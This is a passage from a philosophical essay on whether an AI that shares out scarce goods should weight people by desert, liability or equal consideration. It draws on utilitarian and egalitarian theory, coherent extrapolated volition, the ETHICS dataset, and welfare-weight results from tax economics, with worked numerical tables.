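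The lottery makes the risk depend on the size of the fault, which a machine that maximised a weighted sum could not do. If both people would suffer the same harm, and the user's weight were 0.99 and the sunbather's 1, that machine would endanger the user every time. However, the lottery still leaves a wholly innocent sunbather with a 20 per cent chance of being endangered.

The view is also harder to accept when many people are responsible for the harm. Kauppinen would let the truck hit three reckless students instead of Sven, which in effect counts each of their lives for less than a third of his. With thirty students, the same choice would count each life for less than a thirtieth. He allows that the threat of a catastrophe could override liability, but he doesn't say how many students' deaths would be a catastrophe. Such a discount is easy to accept for three robbers who are trying to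 murder someone, but much harder to accept for thirty people who have had too much to drink.

### Shared causes, and the way back to general desert

Most harms have more than one cause. The pedestrian also knew that cars sometimes leave the road, so some philosophers conclude that she and the careful driver should have equal chances of survival. Kauppinen would reply that a person who drives a heavy machine at speed creates a significant risk, while someone lying in a park does not. This reply is reasonable for the person in the park but weaker for a pedestrian who crosses a busy road at night. McMahan says that when several people share responsibility for a harm that can't be divided, the most responsible person should bear all of it. An AI following this rule would need to rank their responsibility correctly, and a small mistake could kill the wrong person.

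The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a case in which Evelyn and Fred have each hired a hit man to kill Wayne. Both killers arrive at once, and Wayne can survive only by using Fred as a shield against Evelyn's killer and Evelyn as a shield against Fred's. If people were liable only for threats they had helped to cause, Wayne would have to let himself be killed, which seems absurd. But if Fred can be liable for a threat that Evelyn created, it is no longer obvious why Ben's cruelty to a colleague can't make him liable when lightning strikes. The best answer is probably that Fred is trying to have Wayne killed at that moment, while Ben has never done anything to Ana.

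General desert can also come back in when we judge that an act was wrong. Suppose a firefighter ruins her lungs by going into burning buildings and needs a transplant when someone born with lung disease also does. She knew the risk and took it freely, so she is responsible for her need, but hardly anyone would put her last. To make an exception for her, we have to say that her risk was worth taking and a drinker's was not. Knight makes a similar point about two people who refuse a job, one out of laziness and the other to look after an elderly relative.

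Liability therefore requires some moral judgement, but only about one act and its connection to one harm, so an AI could exempt the firefighter without assessing whether she was kind to her neighbours.

The view also needs to limit what counts as a connection to the harm, because a machine with enough data could connect almost anyone to it. If Ben had cheated on his taxes for years, the machine might calculate that the hospital had one dose instead of two partly because of people like him. He could have foreseen that unpaid taxes would leave hospitals with less money, so requiring that people know the risk doesn't exclude him. If responsibility for the shortage decided who got the dose, as McMahan's rule for indivisible goods suggests, the machine would have a reason to search the tax records of everyone in pain. Under a lottery like Kauppinen's, Ben's tiny share of responsibility for the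 shortage would barely change his chances, so the machine would have little reason to search.

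## The view that everyone counts equally whatever they have done

An AI that gave everyone's pain equal weight would give a painkiller to whichever of Ana and Ben would get more relief from it, and toss a coin if the relief would be the same. It would have no reason to check Ben's tax records, and it would consider his past cruelty only as evidence of harm he might still do.

People reach this view in two ways. Utilitarians think pain is equally bad whoever feels it. Other philosophers think we owe every person a kind of respect that nobody can lose by behaving badly. The two groups agree about Ana and Ben but disagree about whether it could be right to kill one person to save five.

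### Each to count for one

John Stuart Mill credited Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, with the rule "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". Under this rule, a toothache is equally bad whether the sufferer is a duke or a footman, kind or cruel. Bentham applied the same thinking to criminals. He wrote in 1789 that all punishment is in itself an evil, so a state should punish people only to prevent a greater evil.

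On this view, pain is bad because of how it feels, and Ben's cruelty to a colleague twenty years ago doesn't change how a burn feels tonight. Henry Sidgwick similarly said that from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's. A believer in desert will answer that the badness of a pain can also depend on who feels it, and will point to Ross's two universes. The utilitarian can't prove this wrong, but can fairly ask how an old act of cruelty makes a new pain less bad.

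Counting people equally can mean giving them unequal amounts. In *Practical Ethics*, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer imagines finding two people after an earthquake, one in agony with a crushed leg and the other in slight pain from a gashed thigh. He has two shots of morphine. Giving one to each would be equal treatment, but a second shot would do more for the crushed leg than a first would do for the thigh. Singer weighs both people's pain equally, so he would give both shots to the person in agony, whose pain is greater.

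The economist John Harsanyi gave a more formal argument. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the usual justification for building AI to serve everyone's combined preferences. Suppose the AI and all the people it serves have the same beliefs and obey the standard axioms of rational choice. Suppose also that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone else does. Then the AI must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities, like the sum for Ana and Ben but covering everyone, and each person's weight must be the same for every outcome.

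This theorem doesn't make the weights equal. An AI that gave Ana a weight of 2 and Ben a weight of 1 would satisfy it. Harsanyi got equal weights by asking what we would choose if we had the same chance of turning out to be anyone. If a dose would relieve Ana of 6 units of pain or Ben of 10, someone with an even chance of being either would expect to gain 3 units if Ana got it and 5 if Ben did. They would therefore want Ben to have it. Critics can object that nobody becomes cruel by chance, so there is no reason to choose as if we might. The objection is reasonable, but Cooper can't make it, because he wants his machine to reason as if it had to live every life.

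The requirement of fixed weights is hard to meet if the weights depend on conduct, because an AI's choices may affect how people behave. Suppose that in one outcome Ben has 10 units of welfare and a weight of 1. In another he is kinder but sadder, with 9 units and a weight of 1.5. The AI prefers the second outcome, because Ben's welfare now adds 13.5 to the total instead of 10. It would still prefer the second outcome even if everybody else had slightly less welfare in it, so it would choose an outcome that was worse for everyone. Someone who thinks kindness is valuable in itself might accept that, but it would be clearer to count Ben's kindness separately than to give his welfare more weight because of it.

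### Worth and merit

The philosopher Gregory Vlastos argued for equality in his 1962 essay *Justice and Equality*. He distinguished people's worth as individuals, which we don't grade, from their merit, which covers everything we do grade, including skill and character. He compared worth to a parent's love. If a father's affection rose and fell with his daughter's achievements, we would doubt that he loved her.

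In one of Vlastos's examples, a man in New York receives a believable death threat from professional killers, and the city guards him at a hundred times the usual cost of protecting a citizen. Vlastos doesn't regard this as an exception to equality, since without the guards the man would be less safe than everyone else. The argument would be the same if the man were a crook.

Stephen Darwall's *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977) explains how we can owe a crook protection without admiring him. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's character or achievements. Recognition respect means taking proper account of the fact that someone is a person when we decide what to do. *The Social-Relational View of Recognition Respect* (Humphries, 2021) explains that people have to earn appraisal respect, while others must presume or simply grant them recognition respect. An AI could therefore think much better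 of one person than of another and still take their pain equally seriously.

But none of this quite justifies tossing a coin. If the AI counted Ben's pain in full and looked at the two records only to break exact ties, it would still take account of him as a person and give both people equal weight. To rule that out, a defender of equality has to add that people with equal claims should have equal chances. Rejecting this addition would be strange for someone who cares about equal worth, because Ben could then lose every tie for the rest of his life.

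It is harder to say what gives everyone equal worth. Kant based it on the capacity for a good will, meaning the will to do one's duty because it is one's duty. Pojman (1991), in *A Critique of Contemporary Egalitarianism*, replies that some people have more of this capacity than others, and asks why we shouldn't treat them in proportion to it. He raises the same objection to basing worth on any other valuable trait, such as reason or freedom, since people with more of it should then be worth more.

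The usual answer is that the trait works like a threshold. John Rawls compared it to being inside a circle, where some points are nearer the centre than others but all are equally inside. Ian Carter's *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021) also bases equal status on having enough of the trait, without denying that some people have more of it than others. Pojman thinks this answer needs an argument that nobody has given, and concludes that equal worth makes sense only if it comes from God. Joel Feinberg gave up looking for a trait and held that when we say everyone has human worth, we are expressing an attitude of respect that we can't prove to be correct. But without any basis, the claim that people are equal may also have little content. Bernard Williams warned that talk of equality goes from a paradox to "a platitude" if it only reminds us that human beings are human beings.

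Pojman's objection doesn't help Ana much, though. If more reason meant more worth, a brilliant, cruel man would count for more than a kind, slow one. Weighting people by kindness would require showing that moral goodness is the only trait that matters, which is at least as hard to prove as equality.

Dean, in *The Peculiar Idea of Respect for a Capacity*, thinks we owe everyone respect, except perhaps people who are "the most morally despicable". An AI that adopted this exception would have to decide who was that despicable, but it still wouldn't give Ana more weight than an ordinary unkind person. Mcbride (2017) argues that the best arguments for equal moral worth fail, but that political, legal and social equality don't depend on that kind of worth. If so, a public hospital's AI could treat patients equally even if nobody ever answered Pojman's argument.

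### Whether a machine should look inside people

Carter's own explanation of equality is the most relevant to machines. In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), he argues that to respect people we must treat them as "opaque", looking only at their outward features as agents. An election official, for instance, checks that a voter is an adult but doesn't test how well she reasons. Carter calls this restraint "evaluative abstinence", and in *Basic Equality and Contexts of Opacity Respect* (2022) he describes it as a refusal to act on evaluations of people's basic capacities as agents.

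States often abstain from such judgments because they lack the knowledge to make them. A tax office doesn't know how much self-control Ben has, but an AI that had read his messages for ten years might know quite well. Carter's argument still applies to the AI, because it is about refusing to act on such knowledge. If anything, it matters more in that case, because the AI would be giving up the use of information that the tax office doesn't have.

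The argument may not apply to every AI. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (2019), Carter answers the complaint that his theory would forbid the ordinary judgements people make about one another's abilities. He distinguishes two versions of the theory. One applies only to how the state treats citizens. The other also bars individuals from judging each other's most basic capacities, and bars the state from judging some further capacities as well. An AI that shares out medicine for a public hospital acts for the state, so both versions would apply to it. An AI that helps Ana decide whether to make Ben her business partner is more like a friend giving advice, and may need to consider whether Ben is reliable.

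Carter's later view is that abstinence suits only some contexts, and that these are also the contexts where we tend to favour treating people as equals. This fits familiar cases well, but it helps less with advanced AI, because people don't yet agree on whether an advanced AI should treat everyone as equals.

Carter's argument also applies less clearly to conduct than to capacities. A court that convicts Ben of assault judges what he did, which is an outward feature of him as an agent, so the argument doesn't obviously stop an AI from counting convictions. It is a much stronger objection to scoring people's empathy or self-control. An AI that tried to determine whether Ana helped her neighbours out of sympathy or calculation would soon be examining the things Carter wants it to leave alone.

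In *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*, Bennett draws on Carter's idea to argue that forcing brain interventions on offenders violates the respect we owe them. If he is right, Ben keeps some claim to opacity even after a conviction.

### Rawls on rewards and punishments

Rawls had different reasons for keeping moral desert out of decisions about who gets what. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he rejected the common idea that a just society would distribute income and wealth according to virtue. Pay depends partly on supply and demand. A nurse's wages may rise because nurses have become scarce, even if she is no more virtuous than before.

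Rawls also argued that justice has to be defined before virtue can be rewarded. He thought a morally good person is largely one who wants to act justly, so we have to know what justice requires before we can say who is good. Organising society to reward virtue would, in his view, be like creating property to punish thieves. People are still entitled to what fair rules have led them to expect, such as agreed wages, but those rules don't measure anyone's virtue. In later work he added that desert is unsuitable as a public standard because citizens with different religions and philosophies disagree about what makes a person deserving.

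The point about order is less convincing when deciding who gets a single painkiller than when organizing a whole economy, since we can know that Ben was cruel without a theory of fair wages. The point about disagreement applies to both cases. Almost everyone condemns torture, but an AI that scored ordinary lives would have to judge whether it is wrong to eat meat, leave a marriage or abandon a religion.

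Rawls treated punishment separately from fair shares. He held that criminal law exists to uphold basic duties, such as the duty not to injure people, and that a just society punishes only those who break them. He called it misleading to think of fair shares as the reverse of fair punishments, as if the state rewarded virtue the way it punishes crime.

Critics have asked why bad conduct should matter to a judge if good conduct doesn't matter to whoever shares out the wealth. Samuel Scheffler defends this difference by arguing that whether my share of a society's wealth is fair depends on what everybody else gets, whereas whether I deserve punishment depends mainly on what I did. The dose of painkiller fits his description of a share, since Ana can have it only if Ben goes without. On this view, a court could send Ben to prison, but the prison's AI should still count his pain in full.

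### Whose wishes a powerful AI should follow

The same dispute arises when people decide what goals to give an AI. In 2004 the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would predict what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up together for longer. It would then act on the wishes that converged. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a person asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. If the diamond is in box B, the AI should conclude that he really wants box B.

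Yudkowsky wanted to include everyone alive, without ranking them by goodness. If the programmers could exclude people they thought wicked, every group would want to control the programmers, and he hoped to give nobody a motive to fight over the AI's first instructions. He also thought that a few programmers had no right to take over humanity's future, and that an AI should leave room for moral views to improve. For example, a ranking made by respectable slave owners in 1850 might have marked down anyone who helped slaves escape.

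The obvious objection is that this gives sadists a say. Yudkowsky's design offers some protection. A person who enjoys cruelty might stop wanting it if he understood his victims better. If he still wanted it, the AI would act on his wish only if it agreed with most other people's. Many people would object, and Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to block an action than to bring one about.

This protection isn't complete. Nothing guarantees that a sadist wishes he were kinder, and greater intelligence might only make him better at defending what he enjoys. Because plans are easy to block, he could also object to ones that would protect his victims. Letting people bargain over the AI's goals could be even worse, because someone who wanted to hurt others could demand concessions in return for giving up the idea. A designer could respond by ignoring wishes to harm people while still counting the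 sadist's other wishes. Even if the designer excluded him, the AI wouldn't have to neglect his pain, because the people still counted might well want it to care for him.

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a forum post from late 2025, suggests that AI should learn the values that evolution gave human beings rather than rely on people's extrapolated wishes, since nobody knows whether those would converge. It favours counting all members of society equally, at least as a first approximation, because the sense of fairness evolved as a bargain in which each member respects the others' interests.

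That argument supports equality less firmly than the post suggests. In the post, the bargain includes doing "bad things" to people who break it, so the bargain might put Ben at a disadvantage. A commenter also objected that evolved values are more likely to favour one's own tribe than all of humanity.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that we should look for principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to find the true morality and build it into machines. Even if we found the true morality, we couldn't expect to persuade everyone else of it by evidence and argument, so we would be imposing our values on them. People might already agree on some principles, such as human rights. They might choose others from behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own beliefs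 or place in society. Or they could discuss the options and vote, with one vote each.

All three methods protect Ben to some extent. Cruel people have human rights too, although Gabriel notes that rights not to suffer harm have wider support than rights to services, and a painkiller is a service. He thinks people behind the veil might favour the worst off, which could put Ben first if he was in more pain. But people with an equal say could agree on a rule that treated them unequally later. Gabriel says that moral principles may consider "the choices they have made" as well as how well off people are, so a fair vote could produce an AI that put murderers last. He also leaves open whether an AI that learns values from human behaviour should leave out people who are "manifestly unethical".

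Gabriel developed the argument with Geoff Keeling in a 2025 paper, *A Matter of Principle?*, where they argue that developers must be able to justify an AI's behaviour to everyone it affects, including Ben. He would presumably accept a rule against helping him to hurt people more readily than a rule that discounted his headaches, because the first also protects him from others.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want people to agree on rules for AI, but they warn against simply adding up everyone's stated preferences with equal weights. If most people judging an AI's answers don't notice a certain kind of insult, the AI will learn to repeat it. They suggest giving more say to the people the insults would hurt, or even letting the person with the strongest objection decide. This departs from one person, one vote, but it gives some people more influence because they have more at stake or know more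 about the harm, not because of their character.

They also think an AI assistant should act as a good assistant would, who might try to calm an angry person and refuse to help him hurt somebody. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives a similar example. If a user asks how to whittle a knife, Claude should explain. If the user wants the knife in order to kill his sister, Claude should refuse, and may stay wary for the rest of the conversation. In both cases the AI responds to what the person is trying to do now, and doesn't need to judge how he has behaved over his whole life.

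### A murderer and the intended victim

Giving people equal weight is hardest to accept when one of them has just tried to kill the other. Suppose a man stabs a woman and she wounds him badly in the struggle. Both will die without surgery, and surgery is equally likely to save either of them, but a surgical robot has time to operate on only one. If the robot gives their lives equal weight and considers nothing else, it must toss a coin, which most people would find outrageous.

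Doctors already follow a rule close to equal consideration in similar emergencies. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 lets an army treat some of the wounded before others only for urgent medical reasons, even when some of them are enemy soldiers. In 2015 the Israeli Medical Association dropped guidance that had let doctors treat the victims of a terrorist attack before the attacker, and told doctors to treat the most seriously hurt first.

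One reason for such rules is that doctors may not know who did what. In October 2015, during an attack at a bus station in Beersheba, a security guard mistook an Eritrean asylum seeker named Haftom Zarhum for an attacker and shot him. A crowd beat him as he lay wounded, and he died. A robot that relied on the crowd's judgement would have treated an innocent man last. But this reason concerns mistaken identity, so it doesn't apply if the robot has clear video of who carried out the attack.

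A utilitarian can also reply that the attacker may kill again, and that people may feel safer if they know a robot would save the victim. Both effects count in full, and in most real cases they would favour saving her. But neither applies if the attacker will spend the rest of his life in prison and nobody will hear about the robot's choice.

Counting everyone equally can also give the wrong answer when attackers outnumber their victim. If three men attack a woman and she can survive only by killing them, their lives together outweigh hers. A utilitarian can then justify her self-defense only if the deaths the men would later cause, or the value of deterring others, make up the difference.

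Defenders of equal respect can deal with an attack in progress more easily. They can say that the woman and her attackers have the same right not to be killed, that the attackers are violating hers, and that she may stop them without supposing that their lives are worth less. A case in Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Self Defense and Rights* (1976) supports them. An aggressor lies helpless beside his tank with two broken ankles, and his intended victim happens to be a great transplant surgeon. If he had lost his right to life altogether by attacking her, she would be allowed to cut him up and use his organs to save five people. Thomson says she surely isn't. The case also counts against a utilitarian who looks only at the sum, because five lives outweigh one even if the aggressor's counts in full.

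But the man who needs surgery is no longer attacking anyone, so the right to self-defence doesn't give the robot a reason to save his victim instead. A defender of equal respect could borrow the idea of liability and say that the robot should save the victim because the attacker created the need to choose. McMahan's argument about the reckless driver shows that this doesn't require thinking the attacker deserves to die. But the defender would have to give up the claim that what people have done never matters.

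Liability would not settle a case in which a convicted murderer and a blameless stranger need the same heart. Equal consideration has more support in such cases than its critics might expect. In 2002 a Californian prisoner serving fourteen years for robbery received a heart transplant, and many people were angry. The ethics committee of the American transplant network nevertheless holds that being a prisoner shouldn't by itself rule anyone out. The man's sentence did not include losing his place on the waiting list.

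In the stabbing case, a designer could have the robot consider clear responsibility for the attack only to break a tie between patients with equal needs. The woman would then get the surgery. If the man's wounds were clearly worse and hers could wait, the robot would still treat him first.

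## Whether weights based on conduct can be impartial

Suppose a surgical robot has two patients with equal needs, a woman and the man who stabbed her, and it saves the woman first. Few people would call the robot biased, because they think the difference between the patients matters. People who want an AI to give more weight to kind people than to cruel ones think that difference matters too. Their critics use "impartial" in another sense, and say that an impartial AI would count both equally.

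In the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill defined impartiality in a way that suits Ana's supporters. He wrote that being impartial means being influenced only by the considerations that ought to influence the case at hand. A court deciding who owns a disputed object should consider only who has a right to it, a parent handing out rewards only what each child deserves, and an official filling a government post only the public interest. On this definition, an AI can take account of Ben's cruelty and still be impartial if cruelty ought to affect who gets a painkiller.

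Mill also wrote that society should "treat all equally well who have deserved equally well of it", and he called this the highest abstract standard of social and distributive justice. It requires equal treatment only among people who are equally deserving. Ana and Ben aren't equally deserving, so the standard doesn't require the AI to toss a coin, but it also doesn't determine how much better Ana should fare.

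### How the ETHICS dataset defines justice

*Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduces ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether language models can predict common moral judgements. The collection covers both impartiality and desert, and about 27,000 of its examples concern justice.

The principle of impartiality is that similar cases should get similar treatment, so a hiring algorithm should ignore superficial properties such as red hair. Paid online workers described how one person typically treats another, then wrote two reasonable and two unreasonable explanations for treating that person differently. The model has to classify each explanation as reasonable or unreasonable. For desert, the workers wrote two reasonable and two unreasonable claims of the form "X deserves Y because of Z", with only small differences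 in wording. A claim counts as reasonable if an impartial observer could see why an ordinary person would make it in typical circumstances.

The impartiality and desert parts of the test don't conflict, because impartiality in this sense forbids only bad reasons for treating people differently. Someone's past conduct could be both a good reason for treating them differently and a good basis for a claim of desert.

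The labels can't settle whether Ana's weight should be 1.5 or 1, though, even for a model that predicts every label correctly. A "reasonable" label means that an ordinary person might say something, not that it is true. To keep only clear cases, Hendrycks and colleagues had other workers label each example again and threw out those that caused much disagreement. A dispute that divides people, such as whether kindness should decide who gets a painkiller, would therefore tend to drop out. All the workers were English speakers from the United States, Canada or Great Britain. The researchers also let the desert label cover merit and entitlement, so a "reasonable" claim need not be about desert.

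### The swap test

Anonymity, a more exact test, requires an outcome to be equally good if people swap welfare levels. Suppose Ana has a weight of 1.5 and 10 units of welfare, and Ben has a weight of 0.8 and 2 units. Their weighted total is 16.6, but it falls to 11 if they swap welfare levels and keep their weights, so these weights fail the test.

| | Ana | Ben | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
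| Before any swap | 1.5 × 10 = 15 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 16.6 |
| They swap welfare | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 11 |
| They swap welfare and conduct | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 1.5 × 10 = 15 | 16.6 |

If the two people swap only their welfare, the total falls, so the weights fail the test. If they also swap their moral records, Ben becomes the kind person with 10 units, and the total stays the same.

*Justice, Claims and Prioritarianism* (Adler 2016) defends the ordinary test of impartiality for people who are equally deserving. If two people swap welfare levels and everybody else stays the same, only those two have a claim to one outcome over the other. Their claims are symmetrical, so they are equally strong. Any larger rearrangement is a series of such swaps. But if one of the two is more deserving, their claims are no longer symmetrical, so Adler swaps desert along with welfare.

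A machine that passes this wider test doesn't favour Ana because she is Ana, since anyone with her record would get her weight. But passing doesn't show that her record is a good reason for the extra weight. Suppose a machine gives redheads a weight of 1.5 and everyone else 0.8. If people swap hair colour along with welfare, the total stays the same, so this rule passes too. We have to decide which differences are relevant before we can use the test to check for bias.

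Vallentyne notes in *Distributive Justice* that someone could think members of aristocratic families deserve more, but that almost everyone ties desert to character or to what people choose to do. That is a reason to base weights on conduct rather than on titles or hair colour. But this reason comes from a view about desert, and the swap test does not support it.

Appeals to fairness also leave open whether conduct should count. Vallentyne describes a comparative kind of fairness, which requires that everyone get the same proportion of what they are due. He points out that "due" can mean either what people have a right to or what they deserve. Suppose there are 6 units of relief to divide between Ana and Ben. If each has a right to 6, they should get 3 each. If Ana deserves 10 and Ben deserves 2, Ana should get 5 and Ben 1. In both cases, each person gets half of what they are due.

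Equal weights don't guarantee impartial treatment either. The economists Greg Mankiw and Matthew Weinzierl pointed out that, because taller people tend to earn more, a government that added up everyone's welfare would have a reason to tax people by height. Adding up welfare this way passes the anonymity test, but most people would think it unfair to tax two people with the same income differently because one is taller.

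An AI that favours kind people because they pass help on to others is open to a similar complaint. If people over fifty passed on more of the help they received than younger people did, the AI would have an equally good reason to favour them.

### When a policy changes the conduct

So far the weights have stayed the same whatever the machine did. But people's conduct can change, and the machine's own choices may change it. Economists have faced this problem in tax policy.

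In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, Saez and Stantcheva (2016) define each person's weight, whether or not the person is deserving, as how much society values giving them one more dollar. A small tax reform that leaves revenue unchanged is an improvement if its weighted gains are larger than its weighted losses.

One of their examples concerns "free loaders". Everyone either works and earns 1 unit or doesn't work. If $\tau$ is the net tax rate and $\theta$ is what the effort of working costs someone, that person works if

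$$\theta \leq 1-\tau.$$

People who wouldn't work even without taxes and benefits ($\theta>1$) keep a normal weight. People who would work without them but don't work now get a weight of zero. Suppose a woman will work only if she gains more than 0.8 from it. At a tax rate of 10 per cent she gains 0.9, so she works and has a normal weight. At 30 per cent she would gain only 0.7, so she stops, and her weight falls to zero. The government has changed her weight by raising the tax rate, though she is no lazier than before.

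Saez and Stantcheva handle this by judging each small reform with the weights that apply when the government considers it. They deliberately set no overall goal for the government to maximise. They warn that a government that counted a rise in the weights themselves as a gain could approve reforms that made everyone slightly worse off.

Sher (2024), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, proved that judging reforms this way can produce circular rankings. The weights give consistent rankings only if each person's weight depends solely on how well off that person is. If it can also depend on something else, such as how much tax the person pays, there are four policies that raise the same revenue and form a loop. The second is better than the first, the third is as good as the second, the fourth is better than the third, and the first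 is as good as the fourth.

In an example from an earlier version of Sher's paper, people have more weight the more tax they have paid. People on the East Coast are equally well off under two tax systems. In one they pay a fixed sum of 0.5. In the other they face a 100 per cent tax on earnings, so they earn nothing and pay nothing. People on the West Coast pay 0.25 in both. Under the fixed tax, easterners have paid more than westerners, so moving a dollar from east to west looks bad. Under the 100 per cent tax they have paid less, so the same transfer looks good. (A third group, in the interior, pays more when the East pays less, which keeps revenue constant without changing anyone's welfare.)

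The same thing happens if conduct sets the weights. Suppose Ana's weight is 1, and Ben's is 0.8 if he is cruel and 1.5 if he is kind. The machine can offer Ben a course that makes him kind. To keep the example simple, suppose the course benefits other people exactly as much as it burdens them, so nobody's welfare changes. The machine can also move one unit of welfare from Ben to Ana.

| Option | Ben takes the course | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Ben's weight |
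|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 5 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | No | 6 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Yes | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Yes | 5 | 5 | 1.5 |

Option 2 is better than option 1, because Ana's gain counts as 1 and Ben's loss as 0.8. Option 3 is as good as option 2, because nobody gains or loses from the change. Option 4 is better than option 3, because Ben's gain counts as 1.5 and Ana's loss as 1. But option 4 is only as good as option 1, because each person is as well off in one as in the other.

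A machine that followed these comparisons could cycle through the same options forever. If each of the two improvements also took 0.1 units from Ana, both would still seem worthwhile, and each cycle would leave her 0.2 units worse off and Ben no better off.

The result also matters for an AI that learns its weights from public opinion, as in Saez and Stantcheva's survey. Sher points out that if someone ranks tax policies consistently and the ranking reflects more than welfare, weights of this kind must misrepresent that person's views on at least one pair of policies. An AI that turned a survey about Ana and Ben into conduct weights could misrepresent people in the same way.

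### Scoring whole outcomes instead

The machine can avoid the loop by multiplying each person's welfare in an outcome by their weight in that outcome, then comparing the totals. The four options then score 9, 9.2, 12 and 12.5. This ranking is consistent, but option 4 beats option 1 by 3.5 points even though neither Ana nor Ben is better off with option 4.

In Adler's example, the score multiplies each person's desert by the square root of that person's welfare. A score like this can also rank an outcome higher even though it is worse for everybody, as the earlier case of a kinder but sadder Ben showed.

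| | Sofia's welfare | Sofia's desert | Gabriel's welfare | Gabriel's desert | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 2 | 25 | 3 | 20 + 15 = 35 |
| After | 98 | 3 | 24 | 2 | 29.7 + 9.8 = 39.5 |

The score has gone up, even though both people have lost welfare and their total desert is still 5. This is because desert has shifted to Sofia, who has far more welfare for it to multiply.

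Adler concludes that deserving people don't have stronger claims of justice, though he allows that desert could matter to some other part of morality. He also shows that if the AI must never prefer an outcome that is worse for everyone, desert can do little more than break ties.

Adler's conflict disappears if nobody's desert can differ between the options. A machine could therefore avoid the conflict by fixing everyone's weight permanently on its first day. Ben would still have a weight of 0.8 after ten years of kindness, and the weights would give nobody a reason to behave better. Few people who want to reward good conduct would accept that.

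The argument from incentives avoids the problem better. Under it, the machine ranks outcomes by total welfare with equal weights, so all four options above score 10. The machine gives a bonus for good conduct only to raise that total, and can drop the bonus if the bonus no longer does so.

Weighting by liability is also fairly safe, at least in single decisions. By the time the machine has to treat the burns from Ben's firework, it can't change who lit the firework. But a machine that set rules for a whole country could influence how many people let off fireworks indoors. If it ranked those rules by a sum that gave liable people less weight, that weighting would have the same problem as any other based on conduct.

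### Ignoring a wish instead of discounting a person

A machine can also leave everyone's weight at 1 but ignore some of their wishes. The economist John Harsanyi, who defended adding up utilities with equal weights, argued in 1977 that the sum should leave out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought our moral commitments to others rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, he wrote, but "not with his whole personality".

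If the machine counts sadists' satisfaction, a large enough crowd of them could outweigh the harm to their victim. Suppose ten people each gain 0.2 units of satisfaction for every unit Ana loses. If someone humiliates her and she loses 4 units, the crowd gains 8, so the total is +4 and the machine would favor the humiliation. If the machine leaves out the crowd's satisfaction, the total is −4.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell took up the idea in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about designing machines that try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. He represents people's concern for one another with a simple formula. If $a$ is Ana's own welfare and $b$ is Ben's, then Ben's overall utility is

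$$U_B = b + c\,a,$$

where $c$ is how much Ben cares about Ana. If $c$ is negative, Ben is happier when she suffers. Russell suggests, cautiously, that designers could make machines ignore such negative concern. He notes that it comes less often from sadism than from envy, and from pride in being better off than other people. Ignoring all of it would therefore affect a great many ordinary people as well as a few cruel ones.

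Critics can object that this also fails to count people equally. Jeremy Bentham held that even the pleasure of malice is good in itself while it lasts. If Ben most enjoys watching other people fail and Ana most enjoys music, the machine ignores much of Ben's pleasure but none of Ana's. It also fails the anonymity test if welfare includes malicious pleasure. If Ben gets 10 units from malice and Ana gets 2 from music, the machine counts only 2, but if they swap amounts, it counts 10.

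A defender can reply that the rule applies to Ana's malice as well as Ben's. This isn't quite enough, because the rule that favours redheads also applies to everybody. The defender also needs a reason to treat malicious wishes differently from other wishes.

In the 1970s, Ronald Dworkin objected to counting people's preferences about what others should have. Suppose Ben wants Ana to be humiliated. When an AI adds up everyone's interests, it already counts the humiliation as a loss to Ana. If it also counts Ben's wish, he gets a say in how her life goes as well as his own. This is a good reason to ignore the wish, whatever kind of person he is. If Ana's success distresses him, the AI can still treat that as a reason to comfort him, but not as a reason to harm her.

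Dworkin's argument applies to kind wishes too. Suppose Ana has ten friends who each care about her welfare a tenth as much as their own. A machine that adds up everyone's utility, including Russell's terms for concern, will count each unit of relief for Ana as

$$1 + 10 \times 0.1 = 2.$$

If Ben has no friends, a unit of relief for him counts as 1. Ana would get double weight even though the machine had not used her record and gave everybody's preferences the same weight. A charming bully with ten admirers would also get double weight. To count Ana and Ben equally, the machine would have to leave out the good wishes of friends along with the bad wishes of enemies. That could leave out real suffering, because Ana's friends may suffer when she does.

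### Which views each kind of impartiality rules out

| What impartiality requires | Deserved welfare is worth more | Favour the well-behaved to reduce suffering | Only responsibility for the present harm counts | Everyone counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No favour for anyone merely because of who they are | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Anonymity | Ruled out | Allowed | Ruled out | Allowed |
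| Equal consideration | Ruled out | Allowed | Ruled out | Allowed |
| Equal chances for people with equal needs | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Allowed |

Anonymity rules out the fit view as well as merit weights. If Ana deserves 10 and has 10, while Ben deserves 2 and has 2, their welfare matches what they deserve, but it would not if they swapped levels. Anonymity also rules out using liability to rank outcomes, because liability makes it better, after the firework, for Ana to be free of pain and Ben to be hurting than the reverse.

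Equal consideration rules out the same views but is slightly stricter than anonymity. A machine that gave extra weight to whoever was worse off would satisfy anonymity, because if two people swapped welfare levels, the extra weight would switch between them too. But it would violate equal consideration, because it would not give the same weight to every gain of the same size.

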